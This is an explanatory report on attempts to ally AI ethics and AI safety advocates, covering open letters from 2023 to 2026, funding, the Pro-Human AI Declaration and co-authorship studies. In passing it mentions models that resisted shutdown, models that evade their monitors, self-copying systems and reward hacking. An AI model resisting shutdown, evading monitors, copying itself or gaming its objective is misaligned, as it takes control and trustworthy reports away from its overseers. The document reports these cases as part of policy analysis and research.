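# Alliances between AI ethics and AI safety advocates: what was tried, what came of it, and why some lasted

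## Who are AI ethics and AI safety advocates, and what does bridging them mean?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and campaigning aimed at limiting the harm artificial intelligence does. AI ethics advocates worry most about harms that exist now and fall unequally, such as discrimination and surveillance, and about who holds power over the technology. AI safety advocates worry most about catastrophic misuse of advanced systems, for instance to make a biological weapon, and about humans losing control of those systems. Since about 2018, some members of the two groups have tried to join forces through open letters, conferences, lawsuits and campaigns for new laws, while others have attacked each other in public.

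### The two groups

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s. AI ethics grew out of older research on technology and society and gained momentum once AI systems in everyday use began causing visible, documented harms. Its members organized around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the two fields' papers and found that racial disparities, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision came up almost only in the ethics papers.

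Much of this research appears at two conferences that both began in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Outside the universities, the AI Now Institute does policy research on how AI affects labour, climate and government. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where the computer scientist Timnit Gebru works, supports researchers who work from within affected communities.

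AI safety has different origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and in 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that destroys everything else in order to make paperclips. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning such fears into a technical agenda. The paper's five problems included reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Today Redwood Research studies how to contain models that may work against their operators, and METR evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AI companies also employ many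 safety researchers.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers post preprints and argue on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, partly because they think they have little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The field does hold its own meetings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists one, ILIAD, for mathematical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

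The two fields also explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher often traces it to a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher traces it to the institutions and history behind a system. If a hiring model marks down women, a safety researcher would say that its designers gave it the wrong target, perhaps resemblance to past employees, and should find a better one. An ethics researcher would also ask who decided that a machine should rank applicants, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

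The two groups also tend to have different funders. Most large safety donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to put money where it does the most good. The best known is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Ethics organisations rely more on long-established foundations. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year initiative that the MacArthur Foundation put at $500 million and that also covers the arts, education and work. AI Now and DAIR each received $500,000 from its first pooled grants, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces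 More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (May 2026). Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is $160 million, 320 times the size of either grant.

A gap like that matters in any alliance. In *Social movement coalitions*, a review of sociological research, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) report that rich partners may take control of a coalition, or appear to, and that poor partners may scale back their aims to win help. The Ogoni people of Nigeria, for example, played down their main goal of indigenous rights and autonomy to gain the support of Greenpeace and the Sierra Club.

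Many people fit both groups or neither. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), write of "two overlapping communities" and argue that opinion is too varied for a two-way split. Bo and colleagues sorted the researchers they surveyed into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, because some disciplines fall outside both labels. The word "safety" is also hard to define. If the field covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, then a study of biased hiring software is safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people count alignment as a third camp, while others place it under safety or ethics.

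### Two standing complaints

Ethics advocates complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument. They describe its reasoning as follows: talent, funding and public attention are finite, so whatever goes to an unlikely future catastrophe is lost to harms that have already happened, mostly to marginalised people, who must wait for justice until the speculative danger has been dealt with. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, against that year's open letter for a pause in AI training. They listed what the letter had left out, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, made the same complaint to Fortune (2023) about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural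 networks who had begun to warn of long-term dangers: "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

Safety advocates complain that ethics proposals are hard to turn into engineering, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument. Even if a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" is important, a developer may not know from it what to change in a model or how to check that the change worked. Safety advocates add that even well-made rules on bias or consent may leave the largest risks untouched. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, made a mild version of this argument in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The centre said it was crucial to address the harms people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that industry and governments must also confront the possibility that future AI threatens human existence.

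These complaints shape what each group wants from a joint text. Ethics advocates will want it to address present harms and the people who suffer them, while safety advocates will want demands that an engineer or inspector can apply and that cover the worst cases.

### Three meanings of bridging, four modes of engagement

Bridging is deliberate work across the two groups, but people use the word for different things, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh separate.

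- Bridging communities means building ties between people and institutions, for instance through a joint doctoral programme.
- Bridging worldviews means bringing the moral and political values behind each field into the open, and perhaps reconciling some of them.
- Bridging problems means finding questions that both fields need to answer and working on those.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for bridging problems. They write that ties between the communities may not be feasible because the two have different priorities and funders, and that forcing their outlooks together could dilute lines of research that do better apart. They do expect that joint work on problems will bring some of the people together later. One of their examples of a shared problem is that methods for cutting toxic speech from language models have turned out to bias the models against marginalised groups. Engineers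 need to know both the ethics and safety literatures to fix those methods properly.

The pause letter shows that people can agree on problems without sharing a worldview. Gebru and colleagues condemned the philosophy they saw behind the letter, longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. But in the same statement they endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media.

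Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four modes in which the two fields deal with their tensions. The modes differ in how directly each side addresses the other's arguments and how far anyone combines the concerns of both. Suppose a university holds a one-day event about AI.

| Mode | Takes on the other side's arguments | Combines the two sides' concerns | At the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | A fairness researcher uses her talk to call the safety speakers a cult. One of them replies that she has no idea what the models can do. |
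| Disengagement | No | No | Someone asks a speaker on the inner workings of models about bias. He calls it a question for the policy people and moves to his next slide. |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Side by side only | Fairness fills the morning and alignment the afternoon. The organisers publish one summary, and hardly anyone stays for both halves. |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | Two speakers test the university's chatbot together, to see whether its filter for dangerous chemistry also turns away students who write in non-standard English. They publish the results with a list of what they still dispute. |

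Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more critical bridging, but they see uses for the other modes too, so the table is not a ranking from bad to good. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and which funders set the agenda, though it easily turns into personal attack. Disengagement lets researchers avoid a divisive quarrel and get on with their work, but it leaves caricatures of the other side in place. Coexistence lets groups show regulators a united front without first settling their deepest disagreements, which may be enough for a campaign for a single law. Its particular danger is co-optation, where one side uses the other's concerns as cover without changing its own priorities.

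### Forms of joint action and three tests

A coalition here is a group of separate organisations that act together for a stated demand while keeping their own aims. How much they give up to do this varies widely.

Signing a statement takes the least effort. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories of its one-sentence warning about extinction a "historic coalition" of experts. It verified their names by email or personal contact, and signing it did not commit them to any further work.

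Sharing an event is more demanding because it takes time and travel and carries some risk to one's standing among colleagues who distrust the other speakers. Sociologists call a group of organisations that come together around a single protest an "event coalition". Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied successful and failed attempts to build one for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. They found that common interests were necessary but not sufficient. Representatives of the organisations also had to see a gain from pooling resources, and to promise credibly that they would contribute their share and work through the inevitable tensions.

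Running a campaign takes staff time, money and political favours for months or years, and its members must decide what to give up when a legislator offers half of what they asked for. Building an institution is the most demanding, because the partners have to share leadership, budgets and standards indefinitely. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, is one attempt at this. Bo and colleagues recruited for their survey mainly through its annual conference because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it draws a substantial number of technical safety researchers.

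Partners tend to need more agreement when an alliance demands more of them. Van Dyke and Amos find that a casual alliance can work when partners' beliefs match only loosely, while partners who meet constantly and plan together need a closer match. Loosely matched partners can still achieve something. In the late nineteenth century, three American organisations campaigned together against adulterated food: farmers who feared Eastern big business, temperance women who thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league that appealed to women's role in protecting the household. According to a historical study that Van Dyke and Amos cite, these different reasons helped broaden the coalition.

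Three tests show how far an alliance has joined AI ethics and AI safety in particular. One is who from each group took part, identified by name and main line of work. Participants need careful identification because safety organisations often find their partners among consumer, child-safety, labour and faith groups. Coalitions of every kind commonly have such partners, as when unions under threat from employers gain religious and civic allies. A parents' organisation may share many concerns with AI ethics researchers, and its support for a bill may decide the vote, but its presence does not show that any AI ethics researcher joined or that the two research communities have moved closer.

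Another test is whether the text contains demands from each group that would require somebody to act differently, such as auditing a hiring tool for discrimination and reporting a dangerous failure in a frontier model. A preamble that expresses regret about bias is not enough if every operative clause deals with catastrophic risk, nor is a passing mention of "future risks" in a civil-rights bill.

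The last test is whether a coalition's members kept acting together after its first win, defeat or offered concession. The coalition held if they did and collapsed if they did not. Van Dyke and Amos treat survival as a separate outcome from political results. They describe an American antiwar coalition that dissolved suddenly after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem.

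## Which open letters united the two groups, and which divided them?

Open letters are the easiest kind of alliance to examine because anyone can read the text and see who signed. Seven letters published between March 2023 and March 2026 matter most. Three were organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began work in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its first letter set the two groups against each other. Its latest includes several demands that ethics advocates had made in reply to the first, and was signed by Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, though not by AI Now.

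### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also called for new AI regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

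Well-known safety advocates signed the letter, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Elon Musk also signed, as did people who work on the ethics of technology, such as Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol; Raja Chatila of the Sorbonne; and Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 published signatures.

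The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models. Gebru and the paper's three other listed authors rejected the letter in a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems", which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

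The letter had warned of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could control. Part of Gebru and colleagues' objection was that such language makes the machine seem to blame, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to answer for their products' outputs.

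They also disagreed about who should decide. Both opposed leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but under the letter's plan, laboratories and experts would write the protocols. Gebru and colleagues did not want academics to decide either. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken. A pause would not give these people a say, because it would change the speed of development but leave the same companies choosing its direction.

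Gebru and colleagues were a little harsh when they wrote in their reply that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Its drafters had raised propaganda and job losses and had asked for liability and audits. But they had made no demands about the reply's main examples.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that many of the signers did not fit the apparent divide between people who feared extinction and people who cared about present harms. Struckman and Kupiec, both MIT students, wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

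Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast, and they hoped the letter would get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

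The interviewees' own worries overlapped heavily with those in the reply. Most mentioned job losses. Others raised misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay of content moderators in poorer countries, who view traumatic material for hours a day without psychological support. Gebru and colleagues accused the drafters of ignoring this kind of exploitation.

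The sample is small and leaves out the thousands who signed later, and everyone who chose to answer had some interest in explaining a controversial signature. Still, it suggests that the drafters could have said much more about labour and corporate power without losing these early supporters. Legal scholars use the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do but disagree about why. The pause letter did not quite meet that definition, since many of its signers doubted its one request. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023) acknowledge that not all signatories agreed "a hundred percent" and add "that's OK".

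### Extinction, openness and the right to warn

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an accompanying explanation, the centre said it chose this format because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted them to know how many experts shared that concern.

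The one-sentence statement contained no demand, so Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it, although the pause letter had been aimed at companies like theirs. Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others also signed, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

For ethics advocates, the new signatories made matters worse, because they included executives whose conduct the advocates wanted governments to regulate. Emily Bender, a co-author of Stochastic Parrots, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", which she said included data theft, energy use and the scaling of biases. Goudarzi asked why companies that found their technology so frightening kept releasing it. Ethics advocates had nothing to support in the statement except its ranking of extinction among the world's priorities, which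 was the point in dispute.

In October 2023, on the eve of the first global AI safety summit in Britain, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signers wanted governments to protect open models and open research. They argued that openness lets independent researchers find flaws, the public hold companies to account and new firms compete. They rejected the idea that tight corporate control of the most powerful models was the only way to prevent large-scale harm.

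Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, known for their work on algorithmic audits and on racism in training data, signed the statement. So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, both prominent sceptics of extinction warnings. The statement therefore allied ethics researchers with parts of the industry, while many safety advocates took the opposite view. A company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and these advocates fear that someone could use such a model to build a weapon. The signers also disputed the meaning of "safety", which they took to include outside scrutiny of companies.

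Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed the open letter "A Right to Warn" in June 2024, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, to allow open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

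The signers were mostly safety people, and no prominent ethics organisation helped to launch the letter. But their demand served both groups equally well. An employee could use the same channel to report a biased product or a model that evades its monitors, and the signers listed entrenched inequality as a risk alongside loss of control. Ethics researchers had good reason to want such protection because Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 had followed a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper.

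OpenAI began releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms shortly before the letter came out, after press reports about the terms, so the letter did not prompt that change. California's 2025 law on frontier models later protected some employees who report catastrophic risks. This is close to what the signers wanted, but the law does not protect someone who reports only that a product entrenches inequality.

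### Red lines and superintelligence

Two campaigns in the autumn of 2025 asked governments for prohibitions. Three organisations with a strong safety focus coordinated the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began on 22 September at the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories wanted governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) gives two examples, bans on putting AI in command of nuclear arsenals and on lethal autonomous weapons. The campaigners have also suggested bans on mass surveillance and on systems that copy themselves without permission.

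More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than 300 individuals and 90 organisations have since signed. The campaign's text lists engineered pandemics alongside the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Supporters made a similar argument in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article for the OECD's AI website that cites fraud, children's dependence on chatbots, and models that had resisted shutdown.

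A list of bans suits an alliance like this because nobody has to rank the items. Someone who cares about surveillance and someone who cares about self-copying systems can both sign. But the signers left the choice of bans to governments, which could adopt one and ignore the other.

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call on governments to prohibit one thing, the development of superintelligence, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories do not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Russell, who signed, said the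 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Unlike the pause letter, this text makes the public's consent a condition, which partly addresses the complaint in 2023 that experts and companies were settling the matter among themselves. Nothing else in it is specific to ethics advocates' concerns. A government could carry it out in full without changing how hiring software and facial recognition are used or how data workers are treated.

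The signatories were politically and culturally varied. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hinton, Prince Harry, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, and the total had reached 134,015 by 2026.

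In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told reporters that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people who may have been unsure.

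Governments were already acting on AI at the UN, but neither campaign had caused this. The General Assembly created an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*, almost a month before the Red Lines call. In late September, officials discussed the risks of AI in the Security Council and the General Assembly (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

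A year later, several world leaders called at the UN for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this in a *Statement* for the institute but wanted "practical solutions". That same week Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still urging states to act without waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti heads ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. By early December 2026, weeks before the Red Lines deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines or on a prohibition of superintelligence.

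### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The Verge reported the meeting, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, posted the opening of the article on its website as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, union representatives, people who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement. Accounts of the meeting name no guest from an AI company.

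The Verge placed the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated 26 to 28 January. Participants had written the text in several workshops, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, and the organisers finalised it after the New Orleans meeting ratified it. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, was surprised at how fast the room agreed that AI companies must not exploit children's emotional attachments and that AI should not have legal personhood. Even the least popular position had 94% approval among those present, according to AI Chief's *AI's political resistance rises*, which retells The Verge's report.

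The institute released the declaration on 4 March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) puts the number of principles at 34, but the document has 33, under five themes:

- **Keeping humans in charge** (seven principles) includes off-switches, independent oversight of highly autonomous systems and the 2025 demand on superintelligence.
- **Avoiding concentration of power** (six) includes opposition to AI monopolies and to government bailouts for AI companies.
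- **Protecting the human experience** (seven) is largely about children, chatbots and addiction. One principle would make companies test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.
- **Human agency and liberty** (six) covers privacy, free speech and the refusal of legal personhood to AI.
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies** (seven) includes criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

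By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Labour support came from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, both faith groups, also joined. Conservative signatories included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies, while those on the left included Progressive Democrats of America, Ralph Nader and the consumer group Public Citizen. The list once excluded the AI industry but now includes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

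Signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles but do not commit to the exact wording, and some endorsed them with reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on internet governance, noted in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) was meant to show that the public agreed. The pollsters questioned 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Asked to choose between two visions, 80% preferred one in which humans stay in charge and companies are accountable for harm, and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. Trump voters also preferred the first vision, by 73% to 14%. Sixty-nine percent of respondents wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that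 it is safe.

The poll's wording helped the winning vision, which combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy and corporate accountability. Anyone who wanted even one of these had an obvious choice, and few respondents had to weigh them against a benefit they would lose. The poll is good evidence that the principles do not divide American voters by party, but much weaker evidence that voters would accept the trade-offs.

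The most notable name on the ethics side is Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app. Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy endorsed the declaration, as did Tech Justice Law, which sues technology companies. Rotenberg, Chatila and Vardi had all signed the pause letter three years earlier.

The declaration's endorsers, as listed in spring 2026, did not include five of the best-known American organisations working on algorithmic discrimination, surveillance and the power of technology companies: the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. None appears to have explained its absence publicly, and the organisers may not have invited all five. Gebru had objected to the Future of Life Institute's philosophy as well as its letter, so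 different wording might not have won her support. The declaration also omits a subject that all five would probably have expected it to cover.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the pause letter with the declaration, mostly on things Gebru and colleagues asked for or complained about in 2023.

| Subject | Pause letter, 2023 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful systems | Six-month pause in training above the level of GPT-4 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; off-switches; no self-replicating systems |
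| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Clear labels; AI must identify itself as artificial |
| Training data and model architecture | Outside audits, but no duty to disclose either | Honest accounts of what systems can do, but no duty to disclose either |
| Company responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives |
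| Concentrated power | A warning about "unelected tech leaders", with no measure against monopoly | No monopolies, bailouts or undue influence over regulation |
| Taking of data | Nothing | Rights to access, correct and delete personal data, including in training sets; nothing on copyright |
| Workers | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Broad sharing of AI's benefits; nothing on pay, unions or the people who label data |
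| Who decides | Laboratories and experts write the protocols | Democratic support for AI's major effects on work and society |
| Discrimination | Nothing | Nothing |

The declaration differs most from the pause letter on power, data and decision-making, where the letter offered ethics advocates almost nothing. Liability, which got four words in the letter, is now covered by several principles. These are real demands on companies, so the declaration's operative text reflects both groups' concerns much better than the letter's did. The safety demands also grew, from a temporary pause to an open-ended prohibition.

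None of the declaration's 33 principles addresses discrimination. Under the declaration, a woman marked down by a biased hiring model could see and correct her personal data, find out why the system harmed her and hold someone liable. But because no principle says that a hiring system must not disadvantage women, the declaration leaves open whether her low ranking counts as a harm.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled part of this gap with a supplement, published with the declaration, that the other signatories did not have to accept. The supplement warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asked for collective bargaining, copyright protection and respect for workers' civil rights. It also did not accept that AI adoption is inevitable. Gebru and colleagues had made the same argument when they objected to the pause letter's talk of giving society time to adapt.

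It is unclear why the main text omits discrimination. The drafters may have expected conservative partners to resist civil-rights language, or they may have included too few people who would insist on it. It is also unclear how much credit ethics researchers deserve for what the text does include. Unions and consumer groups have their own long-standing reasons to oppose monopolies and demand liability, and the many principles on children and family life have no counterpart in either 2023 text.

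### What the signatures changed

No lasting slowdown followed the pause letter. The Decoder, a news site about AI, concluded that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace. One of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought it had given companies "some cover" for being cautious, but he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without it. The letter clearly did attract publicity, which was what most of the interviewees had wanted.

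The declaration has had more organised support. The Future of Life Institute set aside up to $8 million for advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign group Ekō is running a petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, that aims to put a million names before policymakers and executives. Later in 2026, more than 50 organisations formed the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include Aguirre and Tomicah Tillemann, both endorsers of the declaration. The coalition has working groups on policy, technology and public messaging. The declaration's endorsers have stayed together better than the pause letter's signers did, though the coalition is a separate body that does not bind the other endorsers.

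The closest thing to a government decision came on 9 March, five days after the release, when Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on harm from AI companion apps. They were to prepare training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. This fits the declaration's principles on children, but five days is very little time for the signatures to have persuaded anyone, and the state and the institute had probably been talking beforehand.

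A letter's influence is easier to trace when its recipient has a particular decision to make, as with the 2024 letter asking AI companies for legal protection for outside testers, the letters on OpenAI's restructuring, and the September 2026 letter to the US Senate about state AI laws.

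## How separate are the two research communities?

Co-authorship is better evidence than shared signatures of whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers work together, because writing a paper together takes months. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked whether papers in each field discuss the other at all. Both pairs report a wide gap between the fields. Their data do show a gap, but a narrower one than their headline figures suggest.

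### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, 114 for safety (such as "reward hacking") and 102 for ethics (such as "algorithmic bias"). They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

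The keywords also determined how each paper was labeled: pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. Suppose a network has ten links. Five join two safety authors, three join two ethics authors, and two cross between the fields. Eight of the ten links stay within a field, so homophily is 80%. Seven links involve safety authors, and five of those stay within safety, or 71%. Five links involve ethics authors, and three of those stay within ethics, or 60%. Both figures are lower than the overall one because each crossing link is counted in both groups' totals.

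In the real network, which includes only authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If the pure authors had chosen their collaborators at random, overall homophily would have been about 50%.

Well-connected authors do more than others to link the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most connections, homophily rose to 85.8%. It reached 89.7% without the top 200 and 90.7% without the top 400.

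Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, lay on 88.1% of these chains. In the abstract of the version they published in July 2026, they attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their results rank authors.

Most of this apparent fragility has little to do with ethics and safety. When Roytburg and Miller kept the same network but shuffled the labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. In a network like this, a few prolific authors would lie on most of the chains between almost any two groups.

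The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs could. At that distance, ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from within their own field, perhaps because ethics is a loose collection of smaller groups.

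### What the labels do to the result

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328, or 51%, are mixed. The homophily figure probably leaves them out, since it would be hard for homophily to be so high with half of the authors in the middle. Roytburg and Miller do not state how they treated links to mixed authors, but their percentages fit together as they would if only links between pure authors counted. For example, 277 safety links, 214 ethics links and 100 links between the two groups give all three original figures. The same relationship holds, within rounding, after every removal of top authors.

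If so, the 83.1% figure applies only to researchers who never used the other field's keywords, so it does not support the claim that over 80% of all collaborations stay within one field.

The 51% figure should also be treated with caution, because it takes very little for an author to count as mixed. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright". A fairness researcher who once wrote about validating a dataset could therefore be counted as mixed. Authors with more papers also have more chances to use a stray keyword, and only about 9% of those with a single paper are mixed.

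The safety label is less reliable than the ethics label. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and compared the results with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that both had covered. Silva's classification agreed with theirs on 81.1% of the papers they had labelled as ethics, but on only 27.3% of those they had labelled as safety. Most of the remaining safety papers moved to general machine learning or to reliability, which includes work such as making an image classifier cope with blurry photographs. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems, so this does not prove the broader one wrong. But many of the "safety researchers" in the network probably have no connection to the movement worried about loss of control.

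Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they are not peer reviewed and often reappear as conference papers. This rule is sensible for most of computer science but suits AI safety badly, because so much of the field's work stays in preprints. Silva found 2,182 safety papers at the ten conferences, but only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk, the subjects ethics advocates usually have in mind when they complain about AI safety. The network therefore omits most of the researchers at the centre of the dispute, and including them might well increase the measured separation.

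The two fields publish at the same conferences. Silva found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The number of safety papers there grew very quickly. Across all ten conferences, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook the 1,213 ethics papers.

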